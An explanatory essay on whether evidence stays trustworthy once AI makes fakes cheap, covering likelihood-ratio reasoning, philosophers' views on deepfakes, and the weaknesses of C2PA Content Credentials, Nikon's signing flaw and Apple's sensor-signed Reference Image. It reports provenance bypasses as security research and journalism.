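# Can society still verify claims when AI-generated evidence is cheap?

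## What evidence is worth when faking it costs almost nothing

Synthetic media are images, videos, sound recordings and documents that software has generated or altered, usually by machine learning. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a fabricated recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. The word began as the username of a Reddit contributor who, around the end of 2017, was giving away a program for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

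For several years, making a convincing deepfake required a large stock of footage of the target, a good graphics processor and some editing skill. Today anyone can type a description of a photograph, a voice message or a scanned letter and get a plausible one within moments. Creating an online identity with a face, a biography and a history of posts takes little more effort. The forensics researcher Hany Farid, in *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, describes the change as giving everyone access to what used to be the business of Hollywood-style studios.

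Courts, newsrooms, insurers and voters all use recordings to settle disputes, but few of them ever had a way to prove that a recording was authentic. They managed without one because fakes were expensive to make. Now that AI has made fakes cheap, the question is what else can give people a reason to trust a recording.

### Why a recording used to be good evidence

Thirty years ago, a video of a mayor accepting an envelope of cash either showed a real bribe or had been staged by someone who hired a lookalike and a crew and trusted them all to keep quiet. Hardly anybody went to that trouble, so a viewer who knew nothing about the tape's history could still infer from its existence that the mayor had taken a bribe.

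Rini (2020) makes the same point about film studios in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*. People knew that Hollywood could produce convincing pictures of unreal things, but they also knew how much time, money and talent it took, so a politician who dismissed a tape as an overnight forgery sounded like a conspiracy theorist.

Biologists have a general account of why some signals stay reliable, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, apply it to photographs. Funnel-web spiders compete for webs by vibrating them, and the vibration depends on the spider's weight. If one spider outweighs the other by 10% or more, the lighter one retreats without a fight. It can't fake a heavier spider's vibration unless a scientist puts a weight on its back. Other signals stay reliable because faking them takes more resources than sending them truthfully, and most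 photographs used to be signals of this second kind.

The value of evidence depends on the gap between what it costs to produce and what it costs to forge. Smartphones made genuine video almost free, but video remained credible because forgery was still expensive. Generative AI has closed that gap by making forgery cheap too.

### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory has a standard measure of how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

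likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

To use the ratio, an observer converts the starting belief to odds and multiplies the two. Suppose that before any video appears, a careful observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the mayor took the money, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the mayor did take it, the chance that a video exists is 0.5, because people with phones were nearby. If not, someone would have had to fabricate the video at great expense, and the chance of that is 0.005. The video is therefore 100 times as likely to exist if the claim is true (0.5 ÷ 0.005), so seeing it raises the odds to 100 to 9, or a probability of about 92%.

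If fakes are easy to make, any of the mayor's enemies can produce the scene in an afternoon, so the chance that such a video would exist even if the mayor is innocent rises to 0.25. The likelihood ratio drops to 2, the odds of guilt become 2 to 9, and the probability of guilt reaches only about 18%.

Among 1,000 accused mayors, 100 are guilty and 900 are not. When faking a video is expensive, there are 50 genuine videos of guilty mayors and four or five fakes. When faking is cheap, there are the same 50 genuine videos and 225 fakes. A viewer who can't tell them apart has to discount the genuine videos too, even though they haven't changed.

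Cheap fakery weakens evidence almost entirely by raising the chance that the evidence would exist even if the claim were false. In the bribery example, which uses invented figures, that chance rose by a factor of 50. The chance that a real bribe is filmed could only double, from 0.5 to 1.

*Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) concludes that the harm comes from how likely fakes are to exist, not from how many are in circulation or from people's ability to make them. If a currency is very easy to counterfeit, the look of a banknote is weak evidence that it is real, even if by luck nobody has forged one yet. The ability to make fakes is not enough to explain the harm, because anyone can lie and people still learn things from one another's word. The lower number in the ratio also measures how likely fakes are.

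Easy fabrication therefore weakens some recordings as evidence more than others. Harris compares a report that a politician used a slur with a report that the same politician uttered a platitude. Software can fabricate either, but few people have a reason to fabricate the platitude. So a clip of a dull speech keeps most of its value as evidence, while a clip of a scandal in the week before an election may keep very little.

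People traditionally checked a doubtful recording by asking for another one. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, then Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that more than 100 people were present and no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. Rini observes that the videos were so damaging because nobody believed a person could fabricate a matching second one on demand.

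Now that each video of the mayor has a ratio of 2, much depends on whether the videos are independent, meaning that, once we fix whether the bribe happened, the existence of one doesn't change the chance of another. If three videos are independent, their ratios multiply to 8, the odds become 8 to 9, and belief reaches about 47%. Seven independent videos would be enough to get back to the 92% that one used to give.

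But if one forger could have made all three videos, the second and third add little evidence. Adding another camera angle takes only another typed request, so the probability that a forger who has made one fake adds the next might well be 0.9. Each extra video is then at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, times as probable if the mayor is guilty as if the mayor is innocent. The three together have a ratio of at most about 2.5, which takes belief in the mayor's guilt to about 22%.

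### How much is lost

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Don Fallis (2020) bases a philosophical argument on the same ratio, using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of how signals carry information. A video carries information about an event if the video is more probable when the event happened than when it did not, and the larger the ratio of these probabilities, the more information it carries. Fallis illustrates this with the venomous coral snake and the harmless king snake, some species of which have very similar coloring. Where both live, a predator can infer less from the coloring, even though the coral snakes are just as venomous.

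On this account, deepfakes correspond to the king snakes. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes Fallis's warning that video could become "no more probative, than a drawing". Anyone can draw a mayor taking a bribe, so the drawing's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Regina Rini worries about a different loss. Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony, meaning other people's word, and she argues that recordings have served as a backstop for it. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie after the fact. Richard Nixon denied for months in 1974 knowing about the Watergate cover-up, but he resigned within weeks of having to hand over a June 1972 recording in which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation.

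She thinks tapes that nobody plays have a more important effect, because people who know they may have been recorded have a reason to tell the truth. After Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in May 2017, he hinted that he had "tapes" of their conversations, and a month later admitted that he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey's version. Comey knew that tapes had exposed Nixon, and would have been foolish to tell a lie that a recording could disprove.

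Rini expects that a few public disputes over disowned recordings would weaken this discipline. Anyone embarrassed by a genuine recording could call it a deepfake (what lawyers call the liar's dividend), and so would have less reason to be careful. She made this forecast in 2020 and admits that it is speculative. A little evidence supports it. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which viewers of a deepfake of Barack Obama were more likely to feel uncertain than misled.

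The forecast rests on a claim about what kind of knowledge a recording gives. One man painted Queen Victoria's Pekingese, Looty, in 1861, and another photographed her in 1865. Anyone looking at the painting depends on the painter's skill and honesty, much as if he had described the dog aloud, while the photograph gives them something nearer to seeing the dog. Rini thinks people could use recordings to correct witnesses because a recording was not just more testimony. Once viewers have to ask who made a video and whether to believe that person, the video becomes more testimony and can no longer settle disputes between witnesses.

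Rini gives several answers to the objection that photographs remained credible after Photoshop. One is that when a picture looked odd, people asked to see video. If so, video that is easy to fake removes a check that had supported still photographs for twenty years.

Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that trusting recordings has always depended on trusting people. He draws on work about instruments, where someone who reads a thermometer relies on everyone who designed, made and maintained it, without knowing their names. Similarly, he argues, readers could believe news photographs because the trade had rules against faking and punished people who broke them.

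His best evidence is historical. The *New York World* asked in 1869 who could ever again "trust the accuracy of a photograph", after the trial of William Mumler, who had passed off double exposures as photographs of spirits. Two years later Eugène Appert put the heads of Paris Communards on actors' bodies and sold the resulting atrocity scenes with dates and names. Film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of the naval battles of the Spanish-American War. In 1898 a photography editor wrote that "everybody 'fakes'".

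News photography became reliable later, through a change in professional norms rather than better cameras. Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote says that journalists in the 1890s turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult, and press photographers then built a professional reputation on not faking. He concludes that deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse. He reads Rini as claiming that deepfakes change the kind of knowledge video gives, which he rejects. He reads Fallis as claiming only that they change the amount, which falls well short of a collapse.

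That last step doesn't follow, because the drop from 92% to 18% is also only a change in amount, yet it is the difference between believing the mayor guilty and not. Part of the optimistic case is also out of date. Habgood-Coote pointed to the clumsy fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin that appeared in 2022, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga argued that video stayed reliable partly because a good deepfake required equipment and skill. Neither the clumsiness of fakes nor the difficulty of making good ones offers much protection now.

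The argument about social rules doesn't depend on any of that. Most people who send each other pictures still want them to be accurate, whether they are selling a bicycle or showing off a baby, and serious institutions still punish cheats. But while a news agency can dismiss a photographer, an anonymous account can post a fabricated video and disappear before anyone can punish it. Habgood-Coote's reply therefore works well for recordings from an identifiable person or organization, and much less well for clips from unknown sources.

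He makes another suggestion, almost in passing, that seems to me to be more useful than the rest of the dispute.

Perhaps testimony never rested on recordings alone, and people have always checked each source against the others. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also denies that recordings are a unique backstop for testimony. If so, video can lose its special status without undermining the other sources, provided they are harder to forge.

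### Two errors and five ways to check

People judging a recording can make two errors: accepting a fake or rejecting a genuine recording. Groh and colleagues measured both by showing 302 people real and fabricated political videos, including speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Participants wrongly rejected 14% of the real presidential speeches and accepted 28% of the deepfakes that used a synthetic voice. They were therefore about three times as likely to judge a real speech genuine as one of these fakes, which makes a viewer's impression a weak test of authenticity. The fakes were made with 2023 software and imitated two of the most familiar men in the world, so unaided viewers probably do worse now.

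A more suspicious viewer will accept fewer fakes but reject more genuine recordings. How suspicious to be depends on how much harm each error does. Atencia-Linares and Artiga give the example of insects visiting flowers, some of which have pollen and some of which only mimic those that do. If visiting a mimic wastes only a few seconds, insects do better to keep visiting even when most flowers are mimics. If some mimics eat insects, even a few of these may make visiting a mistake.

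Rejecting genuine evidence can be just as dangerous as accepting fakes. In late 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had not appeared in public since a stroke, and his opponents declared that a new video of him was a deepfake. Rini notes that it probably wasn't, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

A viewer who becomes more or less suspicious makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. To reduce both, the viewer needs more information, and there are five main ways to get it.

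A signed origin is a record of a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has been done to it since, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. Such a record helps most with genuine material, whose makers want people to believe it.

Another approach is to mark synthetic content. The company running a generator hides a watermark in the pixels, sound or word choice, and a matching detector can find it later. Finding a watermark is good evidence that the content is synthetic, but failing to find one shows little, because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add them.

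Forensic detection needs no cooperation from whoever made the file. Software looks for statistical traces of fabrication, such as missing reflections in the eyes or unusual color saturation. But developers usually train these detectors on sharp images, and the detectors may fail on low-resolution surveillance footage or a badly lit face, according to Stuff (2025). Forgers can also test their fakes against a detector and improve them until they pass. Fallis told Northeastern Global News that the two sides are in an "arms race". Farid, who has studied such traces for years, told Scientific American that recognizing them is never the whole solution.

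Corroboration is support from sources that no single forger could have produced, so more files like the three videos are not enough. Bank records of the mayor's cash deposits, or a witness who has never met the person who posted the video, would add far more than a fourth camera angle.

The oldest check is trust in the source. A newspaper that has been careful for decades would lose a great deal by publishing a fabrication, so it is less likely to publish one. This is an example of the social practice Habgood-Coote describes and, as noted earlier, it offers little help when the source is a stranger.

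Signed records are the most technically developed of these answers, but it is easy to expect too much of them. They show where a file came from, not whether the claim somebody makes with it is true. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched in print for photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in West Yorkshire. Kodak technicians had examined the negatives and refused to certify them, but agreed that they showed no signs of faking. The negatives were unaltered. The girls had drawn the fairies on cardboard and photographed the drawings, as they admitted sixty years later. A perfect record of the pictures' origin would have shown only that they were taken with a real camera in a real garden.

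Evidence can mislead even when no one is lying. Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination is genuine, and investigators used it to sort out the crowd's conflicting memories. According to a theory by the journalist Max Holland, which Rini recounts, the film also misled them. In his account, they assumed it covered all three shots, but the first came before Zapruder started his camera, so they tried to fit the shooting into too short a time.

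## Content Credentials and the Nikon camera that signed a fake photograph

The leading standard for signing a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Sony. Its signed records are known publicly as Content Credentials. Camera makers attach them to support the claim that a picture is a photograph, and AI companies use them to disclose that a picture was made with AI.

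### How a camera signs a photograph

Suppose a press photographer uses a camera that supports C2PA to photograph the mayor taking the envelope. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that a fixed formula derives from the file's bytes. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same string. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same hash.

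The camera then writes a list of statements, which the standard calls assertions. According to C2PA's (2025) paper answering common questions, there are 20 standard types, and every record must contain two of them. One lists what the signer did to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other contains the hash, which ties the record to this file only. The other types are optional and can cover details such as the location or the camera's settings.

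Next, the camera signs the list of assertions. It uses a private key, which is a long secret number, to compute a digital signature from them. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key, and the check fails if someone has since changed even a word of the assertions. The signed bundle is called the manifest, and the camera normally stores it inside the image file.

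A public key is only a number, so viewers still need to know whose it is. The manifest includes a signing certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular product or organization. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a page really comes from a bank. Anyone could set up as a certificate authority, so a checking tool accepts certificates only from authorities on its trust list. C2PA keeps an official list as part of its Conformance Program, which also certifies cameras, editing software and checking tools.

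Anyone can set a camera's clock to the wrong date, so the manifest may also contain a trusted timestamp. The camera sends a hash over the internet to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the result and returns it. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, compares the authority to an independent witness. The authority's signature proves that the data existed by that time, but not how much earlier it was created. Without a trusted timestamp, a viewer has only the time the signer reported. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), all 187 clips tested from the video generator Seedance had self-reported times that matched when they were requested, but a dishonest signer could have written any time.

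Certificates expire, so the timestamp also helps by showing that the camera signed the photograph while its certificate was still valid. A photographer who is offline can add a timestamp later, but only before the certificate expires.

When a picture editor crops the photograph, its hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA therefore writes a new manifest with its own signature and includes the camera's manifest as an "ingredient". The manifest of a composite picture can list each component this way, and an AI generator can list the prompt. Readers can follow the chain from the published picture back to the camera. If someone edits the picture in software that doesn't support C2PA, the chain breaks, although a newspaper can still sign the finished picture in its own name.

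### What a valid result proves

A verification tool recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. If every check passes, the file has not changed since somebody signed it with that key, except possibly in certain excluded parts, described below.

As with the fairy photographs, an intact record doesn't make the claim true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes C2PA as a "declarative" system, in which a signer with an accepted key can make a false assertion that still passes validation. C2PA also says that Content Credentials don't indicate whether the recorded history is true, so the viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

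A viewer can infer very little from a missing manifest. Most files have never had one, and C2PA states in its security guidance that the standard offers no protection against complete removal. A screenshot or an ordinary file conversion is enough to remove a manifest. *Visual Attribution Limits* reports that every conversion tried with FFmpeg, a common free video tool, removed the manifests from four companies' AI videos, including some conversions that only repackaged the video without recompressing it.

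In the mayor's case, a signature helps to the extent that genuine videos are signed more often than fakes. Suppose, with invented figures again, that one genuine video in ten has a valid camera signature but only one fake in 500 does. The signature is then 50 times as common among genuine videos. The video alone had a likelihood ratio of 2, so the signature raises it to 100, and belief in the bribe returns to about 92%. But if forgers learn to get signatures for one fake in 20, the ratio falls to 4 and belief to about 31%, even though the cryptography is just as sound.

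### The Nikon case

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6 III, a mirrorless camera, its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. The service gave cameras certificates for signing photographs to the C2PA standard. Nikon aimed it mainly at media organizations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness.

Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack got his Z6 III to sign a picture it had not taken. The weakness was in the multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. The camera would accept a picture from another camera that had no Content Credentials, merge it and sign the result as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes his test picture, which contained the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and nothing visible from the signing camera. The picture passed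 the public checking site of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard.

The camera's own key worked correctly, but the camera used it to sign a picture it should not have signed. Horshack had not broken any cryptography or stolen a key.

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Later that month, Horshack had the camera sign an image of a pug in an airliner's pilot seat, which he had made with Google's Gemini. His earlier picture was a photograph of a computer screen, but this one was an exact digital copy of the AI image. It had an odd tint because he had not had time to write a proper color conversion, as he explained in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. The online checking tool still validated it.

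Nikon then told everyone who had registered for the service that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, and that the credentials on pictures they had already taken could no longer serve as proof of provenance. The flaw had been there since launch. A certificate covers everything a camera signs, so revoking it discredits the genuine photographs along with the fakes.

The suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera that already had one could keep signing photos as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Revocation should have invalidated those signatures, but the checking sites continued to accept them. Their software could check whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but that check was off by default. When Horshack turned it on, the software rejected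 his forgeries. He asked the developers of one such tool to change the default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

The German technology site heise online also reported that after Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, other sites still accepted the forgeries. Its *Photo news* said the practical harm was probably small because so few people used Content Credentials. It suggested that camera makers check one another's firmware for such gaps before release, even if that delays a launch.

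*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the actual revocation of Nikon's certificate to November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported a valid signature on a forgery from the Z6 III. Another certified tool, Verifieddit, reported the same signature as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation. The service was still disabled on August 25, 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

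Any complicated camera can have a flaw like the one in the multiple-exposure mode, and Nikon could have fixed it by not signing merged pictures. The acceptance of revoked certificates is more worrying because it follows from a choice in the standard.

### The security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues made the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. The group, which includes researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the US National Security Agency, modeled the exchange of signed messages mathematically to find where an attacker could interfere. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, version 0.1 of the Conformance Program and a selection of checking tools. In a summary for policymakers, they extend their criticism of the specification to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

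They say C2PA promises only two things: that a checking tool can detect tampering with the manifest, and that it can detect changes to the parts of the file that the signature covers. They add three requirements: the camera and checking tool should agree on the timestamp, different tools should agree on whether a manifest is valid, and a tool should detect a change anywhere in the file. They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five.

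Much of that verdict comes from revocation alone. If a tool accepts revoked certificates, anyone who steals a key can sign whatever they like, and all five guarantees fail. If no key has been stolen, a signature still exposes a good deal of tampering.

The specification makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy. To make the check, a tool has to ask the certificate's issuer online about that particular certificate, which may reveal to the issuer that somebody is looking at a customer's picture. The usual alternative is for the issuer to publish a list of revoked certificates that tools can download and consult privately, but C2PA forbids such lists. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this is backwards, because lists protect privacy better than individual queries do.

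They also found that an attacker can replace the timestamp. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so the checking tools will display the new date without any warning. An honest time-stamping authority issues only the current time, so a swap should make an old picture look more recent than it is. This would help someone pass off footage of an old war as current.

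Privacy is another reason C2PA lets a signer exclude some ranges of bytes from the hash. A photographer can, for example, later delete the location from a picture without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS position in an excluded range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a Pixel photograph, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without flagging the change.

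In a later demonstration, Buchanan used exclusions to publish a picture of the winning EuroMillions numbers for August 28, 2026, with a valid credential dated several hours before the draw, even though the time-stamping authority had worked correctly.

Some genuine files also fail verification. The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image in a pilot program, and it passed verification in January 2025. A year later, the unchanged file failed in two verification tools. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

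According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA's certification program, the Conformance Program, relies largely on what companies report about their own products, doesn't examine their source code or behavior, and sets no security requirements for the tools that check credentials. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026. They say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

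C2PA does not seem to have answered the analysis directly. Its fullest response to critics, the September 2025 paper, came out before the analysis. In it, C2PA defends its certificates as a technology that has secured the web and signed PDFs for decades. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the cryptography is well tested, but object to how C2PA combined the parts. C2PA also distinguishes the specification from products that implement it badly, and presents the Conformance Program as the remedy for those products. This would be a good answer to the multiple-exposure flaw, but it doesn't help with revocation, since a tool that skips the revocation check is still following the specification.

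C2PA has a better defense on certificate expiry. If a signer adds a trusted timestamp and a record of the certificate's status, the manifest stays valid after the certificate expires. But someone has to add these in time, and C2PA only recommends including the status record.

### Sixty combinations, two routes

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the standard's weaknesses. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a company combines signed manifests with watermarks and fingerprints. The watermark contains an identification number. The fingerprint is a code computed from a picture's general appearance, so slightly altered copies usually produce the same code. The company keeps a copy of every manifest in a database, where either the watermark or the fingerprint can be used to find it.

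They assumed favorable conditions, in which the company generates and signs the picture on its own secure servers. They then considered the known attacks and errors, such as a missing manifest, a forged watermark or an unresponsive database, and listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might face. Only 20 justify high confidence. In those, either the manifest is still attached and valid and its hash matches the file, or the manifest is gone but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches.

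Both routes need an exact match. The watermark is meant to reconnect pictures with manifests they lost when uploaded to a website, but many websites also resize or compress uploads, which changes the hash. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the checker can no longer be sure that nobody has meaningfully altered the picture. Young and colleagues put such cases in the low-confidence group. A fingerprint match alone never gives high confidence, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

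They recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results, and that investigators get access to the rest. Under this policy, the public tools will return no result for most files until many more products sign what they make. Young and colleagues also worry that as credentials spread, people will start to distrust anything without them, including footage of atrocities from witnesses who had only an ordinary phone.

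### Making a real photograph look fake

The study also describes reversal attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. In its main example, an attacker opens a genuine photograph in an AI editing tool and erases or fills in some insignificant detail. The tool then signs the picture, as it should, with a statement that AI modified part of it.

A crude checker reads the watermark and reports that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified. The politician in the photograph can then cite that result to claim the whole scene was fabricated, even though the attacker hasn't forged anything and every statement in the manifest is true.

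This attack would lose most of its effect if checkers showed what AI changed instead of a one-word "AI" label, which is what the attacker wants. With a small copy of the original photograph and the changed area marked, anyone could see that AI altered a patch of wall but not the mayor or the envelope. The manifest can hold this information, but the checker has to read the whole manifest and websites have to preserve it.

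In the opposite attack, the attacker removes the manifest and watermark from an AI image, then signs it again with a stolen certificate and a statement that it came from a camera. Young and colleagues expect a good checker to catch this if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. The Nikon case gives reason to doubt that, because a major checking tool went on accepting a revoked certificate.

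### Why cameras are hard to trust

Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results at all. On a company's servers, the administrators who protect the signing key want the system to work. A camera or computer belongs to its user, who may be the forger. He can study it for as long as he likes and, on most computers, replace any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. (The conclusion that servers are safer is also convenient for a company that rents them out, but the reasoning holds.)

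They propose a secure enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware that keeps the key and writes the manifest where other programs cannot interfere. They consider the problem "relatively tractable" on modern phones, which can report whether their owner has gained full control of the operating system. Since version 2.3, C2PA's certificates can record how secure the signing device is, so a checking tool could treat a well-protected phone differently from a cheap camera.

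The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 holds Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating C2PA had defined when Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced it in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. In August 2026, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* presented an AI image that passes verification as an unedited photograph from that app. His method requires full control of the phone, and he argues that Google cannot realistically fix the weakness in phones it has already sold. The Microsoft study, only seven months old at that point, therefore looks too optimistic about phones.

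Better protection for the key would not have stopped Horshack either, because he changed what the camera was signing without needing the key. Young and colleagues say that a secure system must also protect whatever goes into the enclave. A manufacturer can leave fewer places to slip in another picture by shortening the path between the lens and the key, as Apple has tried to do by signing at the sensor.

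Even then, someone can point the camera at a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to rule this out by recording depth when the photo is taken, so that a later check can tell a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. heise online considers photographs of screens less of a problem, because an unknown person's picture of the US president has little credibility anyway, while a picture from an agency photographer who was standing outside the White House has considerable credibility even before anyone checks the signature.

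## Apple's Reference Image: signing a photograph at the sensor

On September 9, 2026, Apple announced Reference Image, a camera mode that signs a photograph inside the image sensor, the chip that turns light into numbers. It shipped with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on September 18. In a white paper, Apple (2026) sets three requirements. The picture must faithfully show what the sensor captured, nobody should be able to fake one by taking control of the phone's software, and an outsider must not be able to tell whether two pictures came from the same phone.

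The last requirement is for people who can't safely put their name to a picture. Suppose this time a clerk at city hall photographs the mayor taking the envelope. She wants people to believe her photograph, but she will lose her job if anyone traces it to her.

### From the sensor to a finished picture

Apple briefed Sam Gregory, of the human rights organization WITNESS, before the launch. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own private key when it first starts up on the production line and never releases it. Apple certifies only the matching public key, so Apple should have no copy of the private key for anyone to steal.

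The clerk has to select the new mode, which 9to5Mac found switched off by default in a test version of the iPhone's software. When she does, the sensor restarts in a state where its own firmware can't change the pixels, and it signs the raw values as soon as it captures them. The phone's operating system receives the picture only after the sensor has signed it, and any later change breaks the signature.

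A few details, such as the digital zoom and the focal length, come from outside the sensor. The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs these separately, and they can't affect the pixels.

Reference Image also dates a photograph more securely than a camera's clock can. About every 15 minutes, the phone fetches a signed time token from Apple and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token along with the pixels. Because the token did not exist until Apple issued it, the photograph must have been taken after that. After the shot, the phone requests another token, which proves that the picture existed by then.

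If the phone is offline, it can add the later token when it reconnects, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026). The photograph is still valid, but the range of times when it could have been taken is wider. That range could cover the whole of a two-day internet shutdown.

Apple calls the result a "digital negative". Like a film negative, it needs processing before it looks like an ordinary photograph. Each point on a sensor normally records only one color, so software has to work out the others from neighboring points. It also adjusts the brightness and compresses the file.

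If the clerk decides to "develop" the negative, her phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests, which are designed so that even Apple's staff can't see what they process. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and security chip belong to the same phone. They then do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable and sign the resulting JPEG with Apple's key. TechSpot reports that this signature combines a conventional algorithm with one that should withstand quantum computers, so that people can still check the picture decades from now.

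The clerk now has an ordinary photograph, which she can edit as she likes, and a reference image to compare it with. The reference image still shows anything she erased from the photograph. This would also help against the reversal attack described earlier, because anyone with the reference image could see that the envelope was there from the start.

### Why the phone doesn't do the developing

On the day of the announcement, the blogger Michael Tsai (2026) wrote in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* that he didn't understand why the picture had to go to Apple's servers. The white paper, published six days later, explains why. A signature on raw sensor values protects data that nobody can view as a picture. If the phone processes the picture and then signs it, anyone who controls the operating system can change the picture before it is signed, or feed false pixels into the connection between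 the sensor and the rest of the phone.

The Nikon and Pixel forgeries were both of this general kind. Apple's design has the sensor sign the photograph before the phone's software can interfere, and moves the processing to a computer that the phone's owner doesn't control.

It also avoids two of the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues found in C2PA. C2PA timestamps can be replaced, but Apple's sensor signs the earlier time token, so nobody can swap it without breaking the signature. C2PA also bans downloadable revocation lists, while Apple's devices check a picture against a list they already hold. Bruce Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a device therefore never reveals which photo its owner is looking at.

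### Revoking a sensor

A forger with a good laboratory might still extract the key from one sensor and could then sign any pixels. Apple's second defense is an AI model that scores whether the raw data, during development, has the physical characteristics Apple expects from its sensors. It also keeps a running score for each sensor. Apple can revoke a single picture. If the pictures from one phone drift too far from what the hardware should produce, it can revoke all of them, including those already signed.

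This is a big improvement on Nikon's blanket revocation, because the damage stops at one phone.

But it makes a valid result less final than it looks. The signature check gives a yes-or-no answer, but as Gregory points out, the fraud scores are only probabilities. A genuine picture that passes today could fail next month because of other pictures from the same phone. A reader of Schneier's blog worried that someone could deliberately compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple would invalidate all the evidence on it. Apple could avoid that by revoking only the fakes, if it can identify them.

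Apple keeps the workings of the model private. Gregory considers this defensible, because forgers could use a public model to test their fakes until they passed. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the model would reject a genuine photograph. A court deciding whether a revoked picture is fake would have little evidence beyond Apple's opinion.

### Believing the picture without knowing the photographer

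Gregory and his colleagues began building their own tools for trustworthy images about fifteen years ago, partly because people kept claiming that real footage from places like Syria was fake. Someone who photographs soldiers firing on a crowd needs others to believe the picture, but a signature that leads back to her could get her arrested.

Apple argues that C2PA creates this risk by tying a picture to a particular person or device. That is too sweeping, since a C2PA certificate may name only a product, and Google's Pixel 10 uses a new key for every photograph so that nobody can link two of them. But a camera that signs everything with one key does create the risk. If the photographer once posted a signed picture of her cat under her own name, anyone can match the key on that picture to the key on her picture of the soldiers.

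Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't use it to tell whether two images came from the same iPhone. (Schneier wrote in his post that the system can verify this, but a reader corrected him, citing the white paper.) The system also doesn't need the photographer's location. Gregory praises this separation of trust from identity and the ability to revoke pictures after a failure, and calls the capture method "the most reliable yet seen" for ensuring that a photo shows reality.

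The anonymity is limited because Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which photo, though not of the photos themselves, so that it can revoke pictures. Apple also has a factory record of which sensor is in which phone, so it could presumably trace a picture to a phone if a court ordered it to. This should worry a dissident whose government has power over Apple, though it may not worry a clerk who is hiding from the mayor.

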